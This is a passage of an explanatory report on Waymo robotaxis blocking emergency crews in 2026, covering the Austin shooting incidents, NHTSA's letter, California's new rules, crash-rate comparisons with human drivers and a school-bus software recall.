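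Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that assume assistants and retrieval crews will be overwhelmed, communications will fail and driverless cars will block roads. A drill could test part of such a plan. Waymo could send its staff the requests from 20 December again at twice the original rate, have dispatchers call the hotline at the same time, and measure the longest waits. SFCTA is using a federal grant to work with neighbouring Contra Costa County on coordination and communication plans for major emergencies.

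*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars again blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some had run out of charge, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Lurie asked the state what could be done about the cars' part in the gridlock. Neither software for dark signals nor an assistant's advice could have helped the cars with empty batteries. They needed chargers or tow trucks, and the trucks had to get through the same traffic.

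## March to July 2026: Blocked ambulances and the dispute over the term "edge case"

The December blackout was a single unusual event that stopped hundreds of Waymo's cars at once. Ten weeks later, Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, blocked ambulances on a night when the traffic signals were working and emergency crews could reach the company's remote staff.

### Two blockages in one night

On 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street, in Austin's nightlife district, killing three people and injuring 15. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, according to testimony by Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, reported in The Austin Chronicle. Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026) reports that the car was picking up a passenger. The ambulance took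 another route.

The Texas Tribune reported that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a nearby parking garage less than two minutes after arriving. That interval is a poor measure of the ambulance's delay because it starts when the officer arrived, not when the car stopped, and because the ambulance didn't wait for the car to move. Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the ambulance service, said crews had prepared for this type of problem and resolved it quickly, without a significant effect on patient care or the overall response.

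The ambulance service is well placed to judge the effect on its patients. But the outcome also depended on the ambulance having another street to use and the police having an officer to spare during a mass shooting. The same stop on a street with no way around could have delayed the ambulance much longer.

A second blockage followed a few minutes later. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Four or five Waymo cars were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars south. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the Austin Fire Department, testified that they tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

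The public accounts do not establish why the hand signals failed. The software may not have recognised the gestures, which would be a perception problem, or it may have recognised them but given more weight to the traffic light or surrounding vehicles, which would be a planning problem. More training examples of gestures would help with perception but might not help with planning. Developers also have a reason to be cautious about making cars obey gestures, because a prankster could easily misdirect a car that obeyed anyone.

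City staff expect companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet (305 metres) away from a major emergency by drawing a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that the cars must not cross. Patterson said the geofence on 1 March was much smaller, and city staff said it was not set up quickly. The delay matters because a taxi travelling at 10 m/s can cover 1,000 feet in about half a minute. A late geofence still keeps other cars out, but those already inside need a route out through streets that crews may have closed.

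### What police and firefighters reported

Patterson and Holmes were speaking at a joint meeting of two city council committees on 29 April, where officials described the shooting as part of a longer pattern. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said driverless cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and complied more with traffic signals than with officers. Holmes described a Waymo car that entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

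The complaints about hand signals seem to conflict with the 2024 closed-course tests, in which Waymo's cars recognised officers' instructions, but both can be accurate. An officer on a test track probably signals clearly and in full view of the car, while a firefighter at two in the morning may be waving among flashing lights and parked vehicles. The test results were therefore weak evidence of how the cars would respond at an intersection like Sixth and Guadalupe.

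Austin's public dashboard had recorded 230 problems with driverless cars by early March and 248 by the time the Chronicle reported on the April meeting. The city has collected these reports since 2023 without independently verifying them. They also include collisions, near misses and stalled cars, so the total is not a count of blocked emergency crews.

Waymo did not attend the meeting. In a statement published in Axios' *Waymo will skip public meeting on ambulance-blocking robotaxi* (2026), it said it had already spoken to all five council offices that had asked, more than 15 city officials and "the highest levels of state government". It said it had answered all their questions and given them a confidential account of the event, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The account may have helped those officials, but because it was confidential, residents and other cities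 could not check whether the planned changes address hand signals, late geofences or the choice of pickup location.

Firefighters in San Francisco were still reporting similar problems in July. Mariano Elias of the city's fire department told ABC7 San Francisco that fire engines had ended up nose to nose with Waymo cars in cases where "the Waymo realizes our sirens are on but stops" (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Elias said crews go around the car when there is room. They can also scan a QR code on it to report the problem, but he said this works only some of the time.

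Elias said the department had 31 internal reports, but the broadcaster did not say what period they covered. Firefighters had filed 55 reports by August 2023, so the 31 presumably cover a shorter time or a narrower set of events and can't be used to tell whether the problem has grown. Mayor Lurie said the city had seen improvements over the past couple of years but that the companies "need to do better".

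In late May, a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

### The letter of 8 July

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a "clear pattern" over the previous several months of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. The vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

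Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a gap in a system's specification or performance. He added that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or jailed.

The letter did not name a company, identify a specific incident or say how many incidents there had been, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that Waymo was the obvious target. NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation, though it often does for similar concerns, and it was unclear how the agency would penalise a company. Waymo declined to comment to Axios.

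Morrison told developers to focus their resources on the problem and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He set no performance standard, so companies could not tell from the letter how many blocked ambulances NHTSA would accept. He warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns. Those powers include seeking a recall, which the agency can do without a new rule about emergency scenes.

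### Fifty thousand encounters a week

According to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, a Waymo spokesperson responded to the letter by saying that the company's cars encounter active emergency vehicles about 50,000 times a week in California. The spokesperson also reportedly said that the cars interact appropriately with emergency crews in the overwhelming majority of cases.

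The number is plausible. The article estimates that about 2,000 of Waymo's cars are in California, which would give each car about 25 encounters a week. Cruise claimed 168,000 interactions in the first seven months of 2023, or about 14 a week for each of its roughly 390 cars. Like Cruise, Waymo did not define its term, which could cover anything from an ambulance passing on the far side of a wide road to a fire crew working directly in front of the car.

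If the figure is right, even a small failure rate means frequent failures. The last column below uses the article's projection for 2030, which combines a Goldman Sachs forecast of 62,800 US robotaxis with the current estimated rate of one encounter every 40 miles.

| Failure rate | Failures per week in California now | Failures per year in California now | Failures per day with 62,800 US robotaxis |
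|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 50 | 2,600 | 224 |
| One in 10,000 | 5 | 260 | 22 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.5 | 26 | 2 |

A success rate of 99.9% would mean seven failures a day in California, even though most people would consider 99.9% an "overwhelming majority". The projection for 2030 may be too high, because encounters will probably be less frequent if robotaxis spread to quieter suburbs.

These failures would also vary greatly in severity. A car that yields three seconds late and one that blocks an ambulance for three minutes might each count as one failure. The article cites an American Heart Association estimate that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest outside hospital falls by 7 to 10% for every minute defibrillation is delayed. The article suggests that companies publish how many encounters delay a crew by at least 10, 30 and 60 seconds, which would be far more informative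 than an overall success rate.

### Common encounters, rare combinations

Encounters with emergency vehicles can be common even when each combination of circumstances that makes a car fail is very rare. Suppose one in 100 of the 50,000 weekly encounters involves an active scene in the taxi's path, which gives 500 a week. If a person is directing traffic at one in five of those, and the person's signals contradict the traffic light in one in ten of those cases, ten a week remain. If an ambulance is also waiting directly behind the taxi in one in 20 of those, the full combination occurs about once every two weeks.

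Waymo's California fleet would then meet this combination about once every two weeks. At one encounter every 40 miles, the combination would occur once in 4 million miles, so a million-mile test programme would probably not include it. An engineer who looked up the event in the logs could accurately call it extremely rare.

If there were 1,000 different combinations like this one, each equally rare, together they would occur 500 times a week, or in one of every 100 encounters. If the cars mishandled a tenth of them, they would fail 50 times a week, the figure in the first row of the table. The team investigating each failure could take it for a freak event, even though fire departments would find a car in the way about seven times a day.

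Morrison was therefore right about emergency scenes as a category, at least for a fleet of this size. A particular failure could still be an edge case, but that would be a poor excuse if it came from a general weakness, such as giving a traffic light priority over a police officer, because one fix could then cover hundreds of combinations.

### What each term implies

A company that calls a failure an "edge case" implies that it was hard to foresee, that it reveals little about how the car usually drives, and that a limited repair is enough. Amy Witherite, the founder of a law firm that wants Waymo held more accountable, complained to Axios that the company describes every bad night as an "isolated incident". Under the 2019 definition, though, a company that calls a failure an edge case also admits a gap in the design.

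The term "functional insufficiency" makes the developer responsible for finding such weaknesses and reducing the risk. It also lets NHTSA, which published neither a list of incidents nor a failure rate, treat scattered incidents as evidence of one problem without first measuring how often the cars fail. A regulator does not need precise statistics to act on blocked ambulances, but without them it will have trouble showing later whether the companies improved.

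The two terms are also compatible, because a very rare condition can trigger an insufficiency. A car that cannot interpret a firefighter's gestures always has that insufficiency, even if it encounters them only once a year. Choosing between the terms therefore does little to show whether the car is safe enough.

If Waymo's cars encounter emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week, as the company reportedly said in its reply, those encounters are routine. The remaining disagreement is about how often the cars fail, how long they delay crews when they do, and what failure rate the public should accept.

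Waymo's fleet generates enough data to answer the first two questions. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 randomly chosen encounters without a failure would show that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 100 hours. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would require 30,000 encounters without a failure. The fleet has that many encounters in about four days, but reviewing them would take 1,000 hours.

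Reviewers would also need a separate sample of active scenes, and dispatch records or another independent source to include ambulances that the software missed. If active scenes make up one encounter in 100, a random sample of 3,000 encounters would include only about 30 of them, and software that handled all 30 without failure could still have a failure rate of one in ten.

The fairest comparison would be with human drivers, who also freeze, pull to the wrong side or fail to hear a siren. A robotaxi that blocks one crew in 10,000 might be doing better than they do. But a firefighter can shout at a human driver, who will usually work out what to do, so the same mistake may last longer when no one is in the driver's seat. A comparison should therefore include the length of each delay as well as the number of delays, and allow for failures that cluster, as they did at Sixth and Guadalupe.

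### What NHTSA did next

Morrison told Bloomberg that first responders do not bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off". The interview, carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), also described plans for new safety requirements based on "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. NHTSA aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

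The requirements have to be objective, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes. An objective requirement is easy to write for braking distance but difficult for an emergency scene. A test might have a person in uniform give a standard signal 20 metres from the car. Passing 20 such tests in a row would show only that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 14%, and a developer could train its software for that uniform and that gesture. Varying the tests would make them more realistic but harder to repeat exactly.

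Morrison's letter did not commit NHTSA to publishing what developers proposed at the July meetings. On 30 July, the agency announced a package of measures, which *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes as aimed mainly at speeding up deployment. The package included a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop a national performance standard. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded that this work should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

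NHTSA also began its first major update of federal guidance for driverless vehicles since 2017. *The Washington Update* (2026), a bulletin from the International Association of Fire Chiefs, listed interactions with emergency responders among the guidance's main subjects. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* describes the agency's plan to release draft chapters one at a time, take public comments on each and then combine them. Developers do not have to follow the guidance, but cities and courts may later use it to judge what a careful company would have done.

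The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) asked for the guidance to address crews' inability to move driverless cars quickly from emergency scenes. The matter was still at the comment stage in September, when NACTO described its request in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). By then the letter had put the problem on the federal agenda but had not given firefighters a new way to get a car out of the road.

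### California's deadlines

California had already approved new rules, which the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials send a company a message declaring an avoidance area, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

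In the Austin shooting, the first car blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first 911 call. If the California rule had applied and an official had sent the message within six minutes of that call, Waymo would have had to direct its cars away before the blockage. But during those minutes, dispatchers were sending crews to a mass shooting. The rule will help most where sending the message takes a few seconds, or where the dispatch system automatically proposes a closed area for certain calls.

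The two-minute limit is also ambiguous. The DMV's wording can be read to mean that a company complies if it sends the instruction in time, even if a car stuck behind a fire engine cannot follow it. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes the rule as a duty to clear the area within two minutes. A fire crew would naturally prefer that reading, because the street stays blocked until the cars leave.

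The 30-second limit has a similar weakness, because a company can answer a call without getting the car moved, as San Francisco's firefighters found in 2023. The time from the first call until the lane is clear would be a better measure. The rules do require companies to report immobilised vehicles and fleet mileage, which should supply some of the figures the state did not collect in 2023.

Police can now issue companies citations called notices of AV noncompliance. These can lead to gradually stronger action by the DMV if violations are repeated or severe, up to revoking the company's permit. Officers will probably not issue notices for many of the violations they witness at emergency scenes, because they are busy. Companies must also give the DMV details of any incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours if it is serious enough for priority review, KTVU reported.

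The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it drives. In 2023 it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, then suspended its driverless permits two months later. More limited restrictions make it easier to act early, since the agency has options between a request and a complete shutdown. In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after the cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

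The new rules did not prevent the gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect. Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary asking for more standards, including proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic patterns, KQED reported. A car cannot meet a deadline for leaving a closed area if every street out is full or its battery is empty.

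### Texas, San Francisco and Congress

Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin could ask Waymo for a 1,000-foot geofence but not require one. A 2025 state law created a licensing system that was due to take effect at the end of May 2026. To carry passengers without a driver, a company must certify in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and give the state a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with them. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke the authorisation.

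EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the stricter rules to robotaxis blocking first responders. But Waymo already had a guide for emergency crews in March, and Austin officials said their staff followed the established procedure, so a written plan would not have changed much that night. The power to suspend a company may matter more, if the state uses it when a plan fails.

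In San Francisco, Supervisor Connie Chan proposed charging companies when their cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. News reports called this a fine, but Chan described it as a "cost recovery fee". A fee based on cost alone would be a weak deterrent, because the city's staffing cost for delaying two firefighters by ten minutes may be small even when the delay puts a patient at serious risk. The city attorney was drafting the legislation in July.

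In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in late July. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief were among those who joined him at the announcement, according to his office's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026). The bill would impose duties like California's nationwide, with a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and area closures of up to 72 hours. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how vehicles support emergency crews, with civil penalties for companies that break the rules.

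| Place | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | 30-second answer, two-minute response to area closures, notices of noncompliance | In effect since 1 July 2026 |
| Texas | State authorisation and a plan for emergency crews | Due to apply from the end of May 2026 |
| San Francisco | Fee when a car impedes an emergency response | In drafting, July 2026 |
| US Congress | National hotline, area closures and performance standards | Introduced in July 2026 |

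PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10033, with a status of introduced. The Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass federal standards for driverless passenger cars in the current session, partly because members were reluctant to vote on a contentious subject before the midterm elections. A separate proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would override state and local rules that prohibit driverless passenger cars.

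### Other companies and cars without steering wheels

The 2026 cases from Austin, Dallas and San Francisco all involve Waymo, but they do not establish that its cars perform worse than those of Zoox or Tesla. Waymo had driverless services in 11 US cities in July, so its cars had many more chances to block a fire engine than those of a company with a small fleet. A fair comparison would require each company's encounters and failures, counted in the same way.

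Design differences may also affect how crews deal with a stopped car. The officer in Austin was able to move the Waymo because it had a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's robotaxi has neither, and Tesla intends to deploy its Cybercab without conventional controls. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. On 30 July, it gave Zoox permission to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, under closer oversight.

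Removing the controls is reasonable for a vehicle that no passenger will drive, but it takes away the quickest remedy that worked on 1 March. Crews would depend on the car's software, a remote operator or some other means of moving it. California's rules require companies to give first responders access to manual override systems, which could be a simple control for rolling the car at walking speed. A federal standard for emergency scenes could set a maximum time for an untrained firefighter to clear a stopped car from a lane, whatever controls it has. A manufacturer could tell objectively whether it had passed, and the test would not depend on predicting why the car had stopped.

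## 2023 to September 2026: What the crash record shows and leaves out

On 24 September 2026, eleven weeks after NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes, Waymo announced a new comparison of its robotaxis with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in 841 more crashes that injured someone.

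That estimate is the strongest reason to judge rare failures against the whole safety record. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week and avoid about 12 injury crashes in that time. If regulators halved the fleet because its cars had blocked ambulances, and people drove the lost miles instead, there would be about six more injury crashes a week. Some of the injured would need ambulances, and the wrecks would also block streets.

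This is a good argument against shrinking the fleet, but a much weaker one against demanding that the cars obey firefighters or clear a scene faster, because a company can meet those demands and keep its cars on the road.

### What Waymo counted

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but only those on surface streets. The crash reports are public because NHTSA has required companies to file them since 2021.

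| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |

The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction would be between about 85% and 99%.

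Results also vary by type of crash. These are the injury crashes:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
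| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo's table does not show which vehicle hit the other, but an independent study suggests the robotaxi is usually the one in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and found that the other vehicle had hit the Waymo in 13 of them.

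Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), matches the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by time of day as well as place. It covers 127 million miles driven up to September 2025 in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%). *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) puts the reduction at 359 injury crashes, 189 of which would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

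### Building the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a human crash rate from police records in the counties where it operates, dividing the number of passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets by the miles people drove there. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would understate how often drivers crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi fleet with the same risk would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with one crash in 200 miles.

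People also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the benchmark.

Finally, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8.

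### Which disputes change the result

The weighting has a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calculated a human rate of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive.

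IIHS also handled unreported crashes differently. Its researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on just two crashes.

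IIHS used a very different method but found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. However, IIHS's rates imply only 1.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles, or about 330 fewer over 271.3 million miles instead of 841. The IIHS data are older and cover a different mix of cities, so 330 is only a rough alternative.

Differences in road type are harder to account for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. That may mean Waymo's cars drove on easier roads, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to check. Both comparisons leave out freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate human benchmarks for freeways, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use them yet. Its figures therefore don't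 cover the freeway construction zones that led California to order Waymo's cars off those roads in November.

Matching by time of day raises a different problem. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends are 2.7 to 6.2 times the average. Drunk drivers are part of the reason. A late-night benchmark is fair for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average traffic at that hour. But many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, and Waymo says no public data exist for calculating a comparable rate for taxis or ride-hailing. Teoh and colleagues argue that doing better than a population that includes impaired and distracted drivers does not by itself make a car "safe".

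Empty robotaxis also lower the injury count, since nobody inside can be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect among more serious driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers, but the share was 44% when the robotaxi had people in it. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. But they cannot explain most of Waymo's overall advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

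Waymo's employees wrote its studies, but other researchers can check the crash counts against the federal files. Mileage is harder to check. IIHS had to use Waymo's own figures, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. Jang did not need mileage because he compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The single-vehicle share of driverless crashes was about a fifth to a half of the share among human drivers' crashes, which fits the large reduction that Waymo reports. But the mix of crash types does not show how often cars crash, and the companies write the crash descriptions. The language model that Jang used to read them recognised only seven of 26 crashes in which the contact data showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party.

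Company authorship is thus a reason to want audited mileage, but not a good reason to dismiss the result. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he also thinks the federal data are too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, so a recent update could make the cars less safe without changing the total much.

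### Are there enough miles to compare deaths?

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate that RAND used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so whether that mileage is enough is a close question.

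A record with no deaths would therefore be strong evidence. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts two deaths in the crashes that all driverless companies had reported to NHTSA since 2021. Suppose the two deaths happened in separate crashes, both involving Waymo's cars. With an average of six, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. If the right benchmark for late-night city driving were twice as high, that chance would fall to about 0.05%, and the evidence would be clear.

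The choice of benchmark therefore matters more than another few million miles of driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* that the fatal crash rate in Memphis was 7.5 times the rate in Boston. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, the rate on weekend nights was 6.2 times the rate during weekday daytime. They published these figures before any comparison of deaths, which makes it harder for Waymo to choose a flattering benchmark later.

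### Harm without a collision

All these studies include only crashes, so they miss cases where a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance without a collision. Waymo's comparison also counts only crashes in which its own car made contact, because police records of human crashes leave out vehicles that made no contact. It therefore excludes a crash between two drivers swerving around a stopped robotaxi.

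The harm from a delay depends on the patient. For cardiac arrest, the American Heart Association estimates that survival falls by 7 to 10% per minute, which could mean a percentage of the remaining chance or percentage points. For a patient who would have had a 30% chance of survival if the ambulance had arrived on time, a two-minute delay lowers that chance to between 24% and 26% under the first reading, or between 10% and 16% under the second.

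Even the smaller loss is serious, but it applies to few calls. A bystander giving CPR slows the decline, and another crew may arrive first with a defibrillator. On many ambulance calls, two minutes make little difference to the patient's condition. The estimate is also based on time to defibrillation, so it does not apply directly to a stroke, a gunshot wound or a fire.

The time a robotaxi spends in the road can differ from the delay to the patient, since the ambulance may take another street, as one did in Austin. To measure the harm, a researcher would need to know when the crew would otherwise have arrived, when it did arrive, and what the patient needed.

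### The missing human rate

Neither Waymo nor IIHS calculated how often human drivers block ambulances, hit fire engines or drive into emergency scenes, because both sorted crashes by type of collision and who was hit. Police records could be used to calculate a rate for collisions with emergency vehicles, but they wouldn't include a driver who froze at a green light and held up an ambulance for 20 seconds. Most such drivers wouldn't get a ticket either.

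California now requires reports on immobilised cars, which will supply part of the data on robotaxis. The reports must include how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, but they cover only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. If the Austin blockages had happened in California, the car that a police officer drove into a garage would count, but the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe might not, since they moved after crews contacted remote assistance.

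Researchers could use cameras and location records on fire engines and ambulances to compare how robotaxis and human drivers affect emergency crews. On each emergency run, they would log every robotaxi and human-driven car that had to yield, then record whether the crew had to brake or change route and how many seconds it lost. They would compare encounters on similar streets at similar hours. If human drivers delayed a crew by at least ten seconds in one encounter in 1,000, and robotaxis did so twice as often, about 10,000 robotaxi encounters would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. By Waymo's count, its California cars meet that many active emergency vehicles in less than two days, although only some of those encounters would be on runs with suitable cameras.

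### Crashes avoided and responses delayed

Until someone collects these data, keeping the two quantities separate is clearer. The following table uses a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and meets an emergency vehicle every 40 miles, or 100,000 times a week. The failure rates and the two-minute delay are assumptions.

| Each week | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes avoided | 5, from IIHS's rates | 12, from Waymo's rates |
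| Crews delayed | 10, at one in 10,000 encounters | 100, at one in 1,000 |
| Crew time lost, at two minutes each | 20 minutes | 200 minutes |

Adding the rows requires a common unit, such as deaths. Suppose one delayed call in 100 is a cardiac arrest for which the crew brings the first defibrillator, and the patient has the 30% chance of survival from the earlier example. One person would die for every 500 to 2,500 delays, depending on how one reads the heart association's estimate. The delays in the table would therefore cause between 0.2 and 10 deaths a year. At IIHS's rate, human drivers driving the same distance in a year would be in about five fatal crashes, so the fleet could prevent roughly five at most.

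On these assumptions, the delays could cancel anywhere from almost none of the benefit to more than all of it. The high figure is probably much too high, because it implies more than 5,000 two-minute delays a year. Austin's share by mileage would be about 400 a year, far more than the city's dashboard suggests, even allowing for delays that crews do not report. The dashboard had recorded 248 problems of every kind since 2023.

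The sum also leaves out the delays that human drivers would have caused on the same trips. If human drivers block emergency crews as often and for as long as robotaxis do, robotaxis add no net delay. Adding deaths from both causes also gives equal weight to a patient in an ambulance and a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but one group may bear a new risk so that the other is safer, and statistics can't determine whether that is fair.

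A fire chief and a developer can therefore both be right about what they measure. The chief compares a street blocked by a robotaxi with the same street when it is clear and sees a problem that did not exist a few years ago, while the developer finds fewer injuries per million miles with robotaxis than with human drivers. A regulator could hold a company to both measures by setting separate limits on injury crashes per million miles and crew delays per 1,000 encounters, so that a good result on one could not offset a bad result on the other.

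## December 2025 to November 2026: Recalls and whether software fixes hold

Limits on crashes and delays work only if companies can fix the behaviour that breaches them. Waymo filed at least five software recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In a software recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and fixes it with an update instead of a workshop visit. The filings describe each defect and usually give the date of the fix, so outsiders can check whether the same behaviour came back.

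### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its side) extended, and they must stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off too early.

Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on to get out of the way. The feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

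Engineers trying to stop robotaxis from blocking ambulances could easily recreate this defect. A car in front of an ambulance should usually move, but giving more weight to clearing the way also makes the car more likely to move when it is facing a loading school bus and should wait.

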